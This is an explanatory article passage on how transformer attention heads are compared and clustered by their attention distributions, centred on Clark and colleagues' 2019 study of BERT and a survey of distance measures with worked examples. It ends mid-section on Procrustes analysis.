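# Clustering transformer attention heads by the similarity of their attention distributions

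## What an attention head computes and what it means to compare two heads

Clustering attention heads by their attention distributions groups together heads that behave alike. A language model contains hundreds or thousands of attention heads. For every word of a text, each head sets how much information to draw from every other word, and many heads set these amounts in nearly the same way. To find them, researchers run the same text through all the heads and measure how much the amounts differ between heads. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) applied this method to the 144 heads of BERT, a Google language model, in *What Does BERT Look At?*, and other researchers have since used versions of it to explain models and to shrink them.

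### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers.

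Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information from one token's vector to another's, and the feed-forward part then works on each vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vectors they receive, so a token's vector is a running sum of what earlier layers have contributed.

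The attention part consists of several heads that work in parallel. BERT-base has 144 heads (12 layers of 12) and BERT-large has 384 (24 layers of 16). Newer models have far more. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has 5,120, according to *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026). Heads in the same layer do not depend on one another. A layer is usually described as concatenating its heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix, but *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) shows that this is equivalent to letting each head work alone and adding up the outputs. It is therefore reasonable to count, compare and remove heads individually.

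### What one head computes

For each token the head computes three shorter vectors, by multiplying the token's vector with three matrices of learned weights. They are the query, the key and the value. One can think of the query as a search term, the key as the label on a file and the value as the file's contents. The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$ and turns the results into weights:

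$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product of the query and key vectors, which is large when the two point the same way, and $d_k$ is the number of components in each vector (64 in the original transformer). Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many components tend to be large, and large scores make training harder. The rest of the formula is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and divides by the total, so that the weights for token $i$ sum to 1. These weights are the attention distribution of token $i$ in this head.

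The head then uses the weights to mix the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Finally, the head multiplies the mixture $o_i$ by an output matrix and adds the result to the vector of token $i$. This computation has changed little since 2017, and *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (Jin et al., 2026) gives the same formulas for current models.

Take the three-token input "the cat sat", and suppose that for the token "sat" the scaled scores against "the", "cat" and "sat" are 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, and dividing by that sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. Doing the same for the other two tokens, with invented scores, fills a square table with one row per attending token:

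| | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| **cat** | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| **sat** | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

This table is the head's attention map for the input. Each row is one attention distribution. A different sentence would give a different map, since the queries and keys depend on the text.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

The map is only half of what a head does. Elhage and colleagues write the output for token $i$ in one line, with $x_j$ for the vector of token $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ for the value and output matrices:

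$$h_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \, W_O W_V x_j$$

The attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ determine which tokens the head draws information from. The product $W_O W_V$ determines which part of each token's information the head takes and how it adds that information to the receiving token. The query and key matrices that produce the attention weights are separate parameters from the value and output matrices, so training can change either pair without changing the other.

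In the example above, suppose the values of "the", "cat" and "sat" are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The mixture for "sat" is then 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or (0.33, 0.91). A second head with the same map but values (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0) produces the mixture (−0.49, 0) for "sat". Comparing the maps would give a distance of zero between these two heads, even though their mixtures are quite different.

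Researchers compare attention maps partly because they are easy to read. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) notes that anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, whereas the value half of the head is a dense vector whose individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) instead compares the heads' weight matrices, which requires no input text. Attention maps exist only for particular inputs, so every conclusion drawn from them depends on the choice of inputs.

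### Whole-input models and left-to-right models

In BERT, every token can attend to every other token, before or after it. This suits its training task, which is to fill in blanked-out words. BERT also adds two kinds of delimiter token to the text. [CLS] begins every input, and its final vector serves as a summary for classification tasks. [SEP] marks the end of the text and the boundary between two texts. These tokens have no content of their own, but they take part in attention just as words do.

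GPT-like models, a class that includes Llama and most current chat models, learn to predict the next token. If a token could draw on later ones, the answer would leak into the prediction. The remedy is causal masking. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero. With the scores of the example unchanged, masking gives this map:

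| | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **cat** | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| **sat** | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

In a causally masked model, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row of the attention matrix is the same in every head. Agreement on that row is therefore not evidence that two heads are similar. The second row has only one free number, and later rows give heads more room to differ.

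### Three kinds of map

Some patterns turn up again and again. The tables below are idealised versions for the input "[CLS] cats sleep [SEP]" in a BERT-like model. A broad head spreads its attention over everything:

| | [CLS] | cats | sleep | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **cats** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **sleep** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **[SEP]** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

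Its output is close to a plain average of the values. A positional head picks tokens by their distance from the attending token, whatever the words are. The commonest example attends to the previous token, which puts the large weights just below the diagonal (the first token has no predecessor, and here attends to itself):

| | [CLS] | cats | sleep | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
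| **cats** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **sleep** | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **[SEP]** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |

A delimiter-focused head sends most of its attention to a marker, so one column holds nearly all the weight:

| | [CLS] | cats | sleep | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **[CLS]** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| **cats** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| **sleep** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
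| **[SEP]** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

In GPT-like models, the first token of the input often takes this place. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) sorted the heads of five models from Pythia, a family of open GPT-like models, by role. In three of the five, the dominant role was attention fixed on the first token.

Real attention maps are less tidy than idealized ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) identifies one head in a small four-layer language model as the clearest previous-token head, but that head gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token.

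### The comparison in four steps

Given the same input, any two heads in a model produce attention maps of the same size, and every row sums to 1, so one can compare the maps row by row even if the heads are in different layers. The method has four steps.

1. Run a shared set of texts through the model and record every head's attention map.
2. For each pair of heads and each token, measure the distance between the two attention distributions. The usual measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in bits runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.
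3. Average over all the tokens, which leaves one number per pair, and enter the numbers in a distance matrix.
4. Group the heads so that those in one group are close to one another.

For BERT-base, the matrix has 144 rows and 144 columns and covers 10,296 different pairs of heads. Clark and colleagues add up the divergences, while *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) averages them. Both methods rank the pairs in the same order as long as every pair covers the same tokens. For the last step, Clark and colleagues plot the heads as points on a plane, keeping the distances as close as possible to those in the matrix, and look for clumps instead of using a clustering algorithm.

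The three idealised heads above can serve as a test case, together with a fourth that differs only slightly from the delimiter-focused one (every row reads 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80). Steps two and three give these average divergences:

| | Broad | Previous-token | Delimiter A | Delimiter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad** | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| **Previous-token** | 0.28 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
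| **Delimiter A** | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.01 |
| **Delimiter B** | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0 |

The two delimiter heads clearly belong in the same group. The broad head is harder to place. It is about equally far from the others, and closer to each of them than the previous-token head is to the delimiter heads, because its evenly spread attention overlaps a little with that of every other head. Whether it forms its own group depends on the number of groups chosen.

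### What the groups are for

One reason to cluster heads is to make the model easier to understand. Studying 5,120 heads one at a time is impractical, but if they fell into a few dozen groups, a researcher could examine a few heads from each and describe the model by group. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes sorting heads into roles in similar terms.

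The other motive is to reduce computation. Attention compares each token's query with the key of every token in view, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. According to *S-HPLB* (2026), attention takes up over 70% of the time that Llama-3.1-8B needs to read in a text of 128,000 tokens. If several heads compute nearly the same map, much of that work is repetition. *ProxyAttn* (2025) reduces it by using a few representative heads to estimate which parts of a long input matter. One representative is enough for all 32 heads of a layer in the Llama model it tests, while a Qwen model needs about four. *GTA* (2025) builds a model whose heads share maps by design. It reports up to 62.5% less attention arithmetic than a common design in which heads share only keys and values, with the same quality of prediction. *VTrans* (2024), a method for compressing models such as BERT,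 treats heads with repetitive patterns as redundant and deletes them.

### Map duplicates and functional duplicates

These savings do not all rest on the same assumption. Heads can share an attention map as long as they draw from the same tokens, since each can still have its own values, but a head can be deleted only if the model can do without what it copies. Map duplicates are heads whose attention maps are nearly the same on the inputs tested. Functional duplicates are heads where one can be removed, or replaced by the other, without changing what the model does. The four steps find map duplicates, but finding functional duplicates requires intervening in the model, for instance by setting a head's output to zero and checking whether the predictions get worse.

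Bushnaq and colleagues offer a case where heads with similar attention patterns may carry different information. Most heads in one layer of their small model attend to the previous token to some degree. This behaviour has a common source, since removing a single component of the layer's query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. To see whether the heads were carrying the same information, the researchers compared the parts of the token vectors that each head reads from and writes to. They found about as much overlap as between random matrices, slightly less on the reading side and slightly more on the writing side. They call these effects very weak, and measuring overlap in the weights doesn't test what happens when a head is removed. Still, the result is consistent with several heads attending to the same token in order to fetch more information from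 it than one head could carry.

Conversely, two heads can have different attention maps and the same effect if the tokens they attend to hold the same information. Even heads with identical maps are not interchangeable as they stand. They can provably be merged into a single head, but that head may have to be twice as wide.

Naming a cluster of heads can blur the distinction between where the heads attend and what they compute. Pinier and colleagues clustered twenty heads of Llama-3.1-70B by where they attend in a pattern-completion task. They called one cluster "repetition" heads and another "novelty" heads, because the latter favour the symbol that occurs only once. The researchers add that these names describe attention profiles, "not established computational functions".

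## The 2019 map of BERT's heads and the families it showed

The comparison of heads by their attention distributions began with Clark and colleagues, who were studying what BERT learns about language from unlabelled text. Most of their paper describes heads one at a time, and the last part compares them with one another. They presented the work in August 2019 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models.

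Others had already found patterns in BERT's attention by eye. Earlier in 2019, KDnuggets' *Deconstructing BERT* listed six, starting with attention to the next word, and illustrated each with a picture of one head's attention over a short example text. Such a picture shows that a pattern exists in one head for one input, but finding out how common the pattern is requires measuring every head on many texts.

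### The texts

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random segments from Wikipedia, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. Each input consisted of [CLS], the first paragraph, [SEP], the second paragraph and another [SEP]. BERT's training inputs had the same form, but with some words blanked out.

For a full-length segment, each head produces a 128-by-128 map. The 144 heads together produce about 2.4 million attention weights per segment, and up to 2.4 billion for the whole sample.

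### What the heads do one by one

The researchers first measured how much attention each head gives to the current token and its two neighbours. Most heads give little to the current token. Four heads, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8, put more than 50% of their attention on the previous token on average. Five heads, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6, put more than 50% on the next token. These nine strongly positional heads are a small minority of the model's 144.

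Attention to delimiters is far more common. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to [SEP]. A full-length segment contains two [SEP] tokens, so evenly spread attention would give them only about 1.6% of the total. Early heads often attend to [CLS], middle ones to [SEP], and deep ones to periods and commas. Clark and colleagues suspect that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing when its function does not apply. They saw a similar pattern in the uncased version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, and took this as a sign that the pattern is not an accident of one training run.

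The 2019 study identified broad heads by computing the average entropy of each head's attention distributions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from zero when all the weight is on one token to a maximum when every token gets the same weight. For 128 tokens, the maximum is 4.85 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, have very high entropy and typically put at most 10% of their attention on any single word.

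In the last layer, attention from the [CLS] token is unusually broad, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equal to that of uniform attention over about 49 tokens. One of BERT's training tasks was to judge from the final [CLS] vector whether the second passage really followed the first. Clark and colleagues think this is why [CLS] gathers information so widely in that layer.

They also looked for heads that track grammar, this time using Wall Street Journal articles in which linguists had marked how the words depend on one another. They treated the word a head attends to most as its prediction, and compared the head's accuracy with that of a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word or the one two places back.

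| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy | Fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and its noun ("the cat") | 8-11 | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 8-10 | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Possessor and thing possessed | 7-6 | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| Preposition and its object | 9-6 | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun modifying another noun | 4-10 | 70.4% | 70.2% |

In the last row, always picking the next word does almost as well as the head, so a high score can mean less than it seems. No single head did well on grammar as a whole. The best one found 34.5% of all relations, compared with 26.3% for the next-word rule. In a test of coreference, the link between expressions for the same person or thing, head 5-4 picked a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, close to the 69% of a rule-based system.

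A head can show more than one of these behaviours. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, but words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Either "direct-object head" or "delimiter-focused head" would be an accurate name for it.

### From attention maps to distances

With these descriptions in hand, Clark and colleagues asked whether heads in the same layer resemble one another and whether heads fall into clear groups. They defined the distance between heads $H_i$ and $H_j$ as

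$$D_{ij} = \sum_{t \in \text{data}} JS\big(H_i(t), H_j(t)\big)$$

where $H_i(t)$ is head $i$'s attention distribution for token $t$, and $JS$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For 10,296 pairs of heads and up to 128,000 tokens, this takes up to 1.3 billion divergences.

The formula does not specify the data, but they were presumably the Wikipedia segments, because the example command for this step in the paper's accompanying code, *attention analysis*, runs on unlabelled text. The code averages the divergences, which changes only the scale of the plot.

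### How multidimensional scaling works

A table of 10,296 distances is hard to read. Multidimensional scaling turns it into a picture. The technique resembles drawing a map of a country from nothing but a table of the distances between its cities. It places one point for each head on a plane so that the distances between the points match the distances in the table as closely as possible. A common version minimises a quantity known as stress:

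$$\text{stress} = \sum_{i<j} \big(D_{ij} - \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert\big)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of head $i$ on the plane, and $\lVert p_i - p_j \rVert$ is the straight-line distance between heads $i$ and $j$. The computer typically starts with the points in random positions, then repeatedly moves them to reduce the stress until the stress stops falling.

Clark and colleagues cite a 1964 paper by Joseph Kruskal, who developed a less demanding version of multidimensional scaling. It requires only that pairs further apart in the table also be further apart on the plane. Clark and colleagues, however, describe their plot as approximating the distances themselves. In either version, the axes have no meaning. Only the distances between points matter, so rotating or flipping the plot does not change what it shows.

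A flat map usually distorts the distances between heads. In the earlier example of idealised heads, the broad head has a divergence of 0.28 from both the previous-token head and delimiter head A, while those two are 0.62 apart. No flat drawing can reproduce these numbers, because the route through the broad head would be 0.56 long, which is shorter than the straight line between the other two. The arrangement with the lowest stress puts the three points on a line with the broad head in the middle. The broad head is then 0.30 from each of the others, and they are 0.60 apart, so every distance is off by 0.02.

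That error is small, but others can be large. Suppose four heads are all exactly 1 apart. Three of them can form a triangle with equal sides, but the fourth would have to lie above the page. The closest fit on a plane is a square with sides of 0.85 and diagonals of 1.21, which makes some pairs look much closer than others, although all six true distances are the same. With 144 heads the constraint is even tighter, because 288 coordinates have to represent 10,296 distances. If many heads are far from one another, some of their points will land close together only because the plane has no room to keep them apart.

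### The groups in the plot

Clark and colleagues report "several clear clusters of heads that behave similarly". The clusters often correspond to behaviours the researchers had already described, though they found interpretable behaviours in only some of the heads. Heads in the same layer are often fairly close to one another.

The match between clusters and behaviours proves less than it may seem to, because both come from attention weights. If two heads each give 60% of every token's attention to the previous token, their divergence cannot exceed 0.4 bits, even if they differ completely on the rest. Heads that share a strong positional pattern must therefore be fairly close in the distance matrix. The plot still shows how the families lie relative to one another and where the heads that fit no description fall.

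Heads in the same layer may be close for a similar reason. The delimiter that receives the most attention changes with depth, so heads at the same depth often send much of their attention to the same token, and this alone makes their distributions more alike.

### Why the closeness within layers was surprising

The usual argument for giving a layer several heads is that they can attend to different positions and pick up different information. If so, heads with nearly the same attention distributions look like a waste. Clark and colleagues, however, call their finding "a bit surprising" because of a machine translation experiment from the year before.

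That experiment, *Multi-Head Attention with Disagreement Regularization* (2018), added a term to the training objective that rewards heads for differing from one another. It tested three forms of the term, each for a different part of the attention computation, on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation. Translation improved in both cases. A base-sized transformer with the added term performed about as well as the larger standard model and trained nearly twice as fast.

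The extra reward for diversity could only help because ordinary training had left the heads less diverse than was useful. BERT was trained without such a reward, so its similar heads are perhaps not so strange, even though one might expect training to produce diversity if it helps that much. The experiment also tested translation, and its result may not carry over to filling in blanked-out words.

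Clark and colleagues suggest attention dropout as one possible explanation for the similarity between heads. During training, dropout randomly sets some attention weights to zero, so the model cannot rely on any one of them. The researchers do not explain how this would produce similar heads, but the likely reasoning is that similar heads serve as backups. Suppose dropout removes each weight with a probability of 10%, and the model needs information from a particular token. If only one head attends to that token, the model loses the connection 10% of the time. If two heads do, and dropout acts on them independently, the model loses both connections only 1% of the time. Training would then favour some duplication.

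Clark and colleagues did not test this guess, which would require training models with different amounts of dropout and comparing the distances between their heads. Later researchers took up the question. The backup argument also assumes that the second head copies the same information from the token, but heads with similar attention maps may copy different information.

### Groups without a clustering algorithm

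Multidimensional scaling gives each head a position but doesn't assign it to a group. Although Clark and colleagues headed this part of their paper "Clustering Attention Heads", they found the groups by eye. The paper doesn't give the number of groups, a list of the heads in each, or a rule for placing a head that lies between two clumps, so two readers could draw different boundaries without either being wrong.

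The paper also gives no stress value or other measure of how far the plot departs from the distance matrix, so a reader cannot tell from the plot whether two neighbouring points represent similar heads or only appear close because of the projection to two dimensions. Anyone can check a given pair by recomputing the matrix with the released code.

The researchers also don't report whether the groups stay the same when the analysis is repeated with another thousand segments, a different kind of text or new starting positions for the points. They looked at a second version of BERT when studying attention to [SEP], but they don't describe doing so for the clusters.

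Another difficulty is that each behaviour label comes from its own analysis. Positional heads are identified by a share of attention, broad heads by entropy, and grammatical heads by accuracy on newspaper text. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) later criticised research on head roles more generally for lacking standard scores across studies and roles, and for often using averages as scores. An average of 50% on the previous token, for instance, could come from a head that always gives that token half of its attention, or from one that gives it full attention half of the time. The two heads would get the same label, even though their attention distributions differ on every token.

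Later researchers grouped heads more explicitly. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and colleagues argued that earlier work had found patterns by heuristic methods, and they set out to cluster BERT's heads more systematically. Others sorted the heads of BERT-large into families using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* applies the earlier idea of placing heads in a space according to their distances to several language models, but it computes the distances from handcrafted features of the attention maps instead of comparing the distributions token by token.

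## Measures of distance between attention distributions

Clark and colleagues measured the difference between two heads with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Many other measures exist, and two sensible ones can identify different heads as most alike. Row-based measures compare two attention maps one attending token at a time and then average over the tokens. Whole-map measures compare the two maps in a single step.

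In the formulas for row-based measures, $p$ and $q$ are two heads' attention distributions for the same token, $p_j$ is the weight that $p$ gives to token $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens the heads can attend to.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance

The JS divergence builds on an older measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of 1951:

$$KL(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \log_2 \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

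It is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as $p$ puts weight on tokens to which $q$ gives little. For comparing heads it has two drawbacks. The result depends on which head comes first, and it is infinite if $q$ gives no weight at all to a token that $p$ attends to. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022), which compares a model's attention with that of human readers, credits a 1991 paper by Lin with the symmetric variant. The JS divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two:

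$$JS(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2} KL(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} KL(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

The average $m$ gives some weight to every token that either head attends to, so the divergence is always finite. Since $p_j$ is at most twice $m_j$, no base-2 logarithm in the sum exceeds 1, and the divergence ranges from 0 to 1 bit. With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.693, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same base.

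The JS distance is the square root of the JS divergence. Unlike the divergence, it obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two heads is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. The divergences between the three idealised heads (0.28, 0.28 and 0.62) could not be drawn as the sides of a triangle, but their JS distances (0.53, 0.53 and 0.79) can.

For a single token, the divergence and its square root, the distance, always rank pairs of heads in the same order, but their averages over tokens may not. Suppose one pair of heads has divergences of 0 and 0.8 on two tokens, and another pair has 0.3 on both. The second pair is closer by average divergence (0.3 against 0.4), but the first is closer by average distance (0.45 against 0.55). Taking the square root reduces the weight of large divergences relative to small ones, so averaging distances favours pairs that agree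 on most tokens and differ sharply on a few.

Researchers do not always distinguish Jensen-Shannon divergence from Jensen-Shannon distance. Clark and colleagues sum divergences in their formula but describe their plot as showing "Jensen-Shannon distance". *On Attention Redundancy* (Bian, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites Clark and colleagues for the distance and averages it.

Papers can also use different formulas under the same name. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compares the attention of several Llama-based models. Its printed formula for the J-S divergence takes the mean of $KL(p \,\|\, q)$ and $KL(q \,\|\, p)$ for each row, without the average distribution $m$, and adds up the rows. This is symmetric but has no upper limit. For the distributions (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), it gives 0.075 bits,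 while the JS divergence is 0.019 bits. The lack of a limit matters little for the paper's own argument, which compares each value with a reference value from the same formula. But its figures are not comparable with those of Clark and colleagues.

### Cosine similarity, correlation and the Bhattacharyya coefficient

Cosine similarity treats the two distributions as arrows and measures the angle between them:

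$$\cos(p, q) = \frac{\sum_j p_j q_j}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert}, \qquad \lVert p \rVert = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j p_j^2}$$

Attention weights are never negative, so the cosine similarity lies between 0, when the heads attend to no token in common, and 1, when the distributions are identical. The corresponding distance is $1 - \cos(p, q)$. *EIT* (2022), which proposes a transformer variant, measures how alike a layer's heads are by averaging the row-by-row similarity over all tokens and all pairs of heads.

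Pearson correlation first subtracts the average from each set of weights. The weights always sum to 1, so the average is always $1/n$:

$$r(p, q) = \frac{\sum_j (p_j - \frac{1}{n})(q_j - \frac{1}{n})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j - \frac{1}{n})^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_j (q_j - \frac{1}{n})^2}}$$

The Pearson correlation $r$ between two heads is the cosine similarity of their attention distributions after subtracting the uniform distribution from each. It ranges from −1 to 1, and Bian and colleagues convert it to a distance between 0 and 1 with $(1 - r)/2$. Others use $1 - r$, which ranges from 0 to 2, so the two versions need different thresholds.

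Pearson correlation does not reflect how sharply a head focuses. The distributions (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) have a correlation of 1, although their JS divergence is 0.067 bits. Correlation is also undefined for perfectly even attention, because the formula divides zero by zero, and it is unstable for nearly even attention. For example, the correlation of (0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24) with (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) is 0.82, but swapping the 0.26 and the 0.24 changes it to −0.82. Broad heads produce many such rows, so correlation is a poor choice for clustering them.

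The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures how far two distributions overlap:

$$BC(p, q) = \sum_j \sqrt{p_j q_j}$$

The Bhattacharyya coefficient, $BC = \sum \sqrt{p(x)q(x)}$, is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no common token, and $1 - BC$ serves as a distance. In text copies of Bian and colleagues' appendix, the formula reads $\sum p(x)q(x)$, possibly because the square root sign was lost in conversion. Without the root, a head that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens would be at a distance of 0.75 from itself. Bian and colleagues require every measure to give zero for a head compared with itself, so they presumably computed the version with the root.

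Two other well-known measures, the Hellinger distance $\sqrt{1 - BC}$ and the Fisher-Rao distance $2 \arccos BC$, depend only on the Bhattacharyya coefficient. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) points out that both therefore rank pairs of distributions by similarity exactly as the coefficient does. Averaging over tokens can change this order, as it can with the square root of the JS divergence.

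### Two pairs that change places

Consider two pairs of attention distributions over four tokens. In pair A, (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1, 0), both heads put 90% of their attention on the first token but put the rest on different tokens. In pair B, (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), one head spreads its attention evenly and the other puts more on the first token.

| Measure | Pair A | Pair B | Closer pair |
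|---|---|---|---|
| JS divergence (bits) | 0.100 | 0.019 | B |
| JS distance | 0.316 | 0.136 | B |
| Bhattacharyya, $1 - BC$ | 0.100 | 0.013 | B |
| Cosine, $1 - \cos$ | 0.012 | 0.055 | A |
| Straight-line distance | 0.141 | 0.173 | A |
| Share of attention moved | 0.10 | 0.15 | A |
| Pearson, $(1 - r)/2$ | 0.009 | undefined | none |

The cosine distance between the heads in pair A is less than a quarter of that in pair B, but the JS divergence between them is more than five times that in pair B.

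The cosine result comes from squaring the weights. In pair A, the shared weight of 0.9 contributes 0.81 to the numerator, and each vector has a squared length of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The similarity is therefore 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, and the disagreement over the remaining 10% barely lowers it. Even attention gives a shorter vector, with length 0.5 in pair B compared with 0.91 for the vectors in pair A. Moving the tip of a shorter vector by the same distance turns it through a larger angle. The angle is 19 degrees in pair B and 9 degrees in pair A.

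The JS divergence depends on how large a change is relative to the weight already there. When two distributions are close, a good approximation in bits is

$$JS(p, q) \approx \frac{1}{8 \ln 2} \sum_j \frac{(p_j - q_j)^2}{m_j}$$

Because the average weight $m_j$ is in the denominator, a given difference counts for more on a token that gets little attention. In pair B, every token has a fair amount of weight in both heads, and the changes are proportionally modest. In pair A, each head attends to a token that the other gives no weight. The heads agree on 90% of their attention and share none of the other 10%, so the divergence is exactly 0.1 bits. This is the maximum for that 10%, however the heads distribute it, and the limit becomes important when a delimiter takes most of the attention.

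Which ranking is better depends on the purpose. The JS divergence is suited to testing whether two heads attend to the same tokens. Absolute differences in the weights matter more for a head's output, because the output is a sum of values multiplied by those weights. The heads in pair B place 15% of their attention differently, compared with 10% in pair A, so if the tokens' values all differ by about the same amount, the outputs in pair B will differ more.

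### Comparing whole maps

Let $A$ and $B$ be two heads' attention maps for the same input, with one row per attending token. The simplest whole-map measure is the Frobenius norm of their difference:

$$\lVert A - B \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} - B_{ij})^2}$$

The Frobenius distance between two attention maps is zero if they are identical and at most $\sqrt{2n}$ for an input of $n$ tokens, or 16 for 128 tokens. Long inputs can therefore produce larger distances than short ones and count for more in an average, unless the researcher corrects for length. Like the straight-line distance in the table, the Frobenius distance ignores how large a change is relative to the original weight.

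A common alternative is to flatten each map by joining its rows into one long list, then take the cosine similarity of the two lists. This also ranges from 0 to 1, but peaked rows dominate the result because a row with all its weight on one token has a Euclidean length of 1, while an even row over 128 tokens has a length of only 0.09. For example, suppose an input has 128 tokens, and consider just two rows. In the first, both heads attend only to the same token. In the second, one head spreads its attention evenly over the first 64 tokens and the other over the last 64. The row-by-row similarities are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the flattened similarity is 0.98.

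Pearson correlation also works on flattened maps. Pinier and colleagues cluster heads using $1 - r$ on flattened attention profiles. In GPT-like models, the result depends heavily on how the analyst treats the cells that causal masking sets to zero. For example, suppose one head's masked map of "the cat sat" has rows (1, 0, 0), (0.73, 0.27, 0) and (0.09, 0.67, 0.24), and a second head swaps the weights of "the" and "cat" in the last two rows. The correlation is 0.51 over all nine cells, 0.12 without the three masked cells, and −0.71 without the first row as well. The two heads have opposite preferences, and their maps seem similar only because the masked cells and the first row are the same in every masked head. *SlimKV* (2026), a method for compressing the keys and values that a model stores, restricts the comparison to the unmasked cells.

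The same paper also compares maps by their profiles. One profile sums the attention at each distance between the attending token and its target, and another sums the attention each token receives. The JS divergence between two profiles is easy to compute, but a profile discards much of the information in the map. For example, if every token attends only to itself in one head and evenly to all tokens in another, each token receives the same total attention in both heads, so the divergence between their received-attention profiles is zero.

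### Measures that compare relationships between rows

Distance correlation, Procrustes analysis and canonical correlation treat each attention map as a cloud of $n$ points, one for each row. They compare how the points are arranged in two clouds, rather than comparing the maps cell by cell.

For distance correlation, one first computes the straight-line distance between every two rows of $A$, and likewise for $B$. From each entry in these two tables one subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column, and adds the overall average. With $a_{kl}$ and $b_{kl}$ for the results,

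$$dCor(A, B) = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k,l} a_{kl} b_{kl}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} a_{kl}^2} \, \sqrt{\sum_{k,l} b_{kl}^2}}}$$

The distance correlation (dCor) between two heads runs from 0 to 1. It is high if tokens with similar attention distributions in one head also have similar distributions in the other. Bian and colleagues use $1 - dCor$ as the distance.

Procrustes analysis moves both clouds to the same centre, scales them to the same size, and rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible. If $A_c$ and $B_c$ are the maps after subtracting each column's average, a common form of the coefficient is

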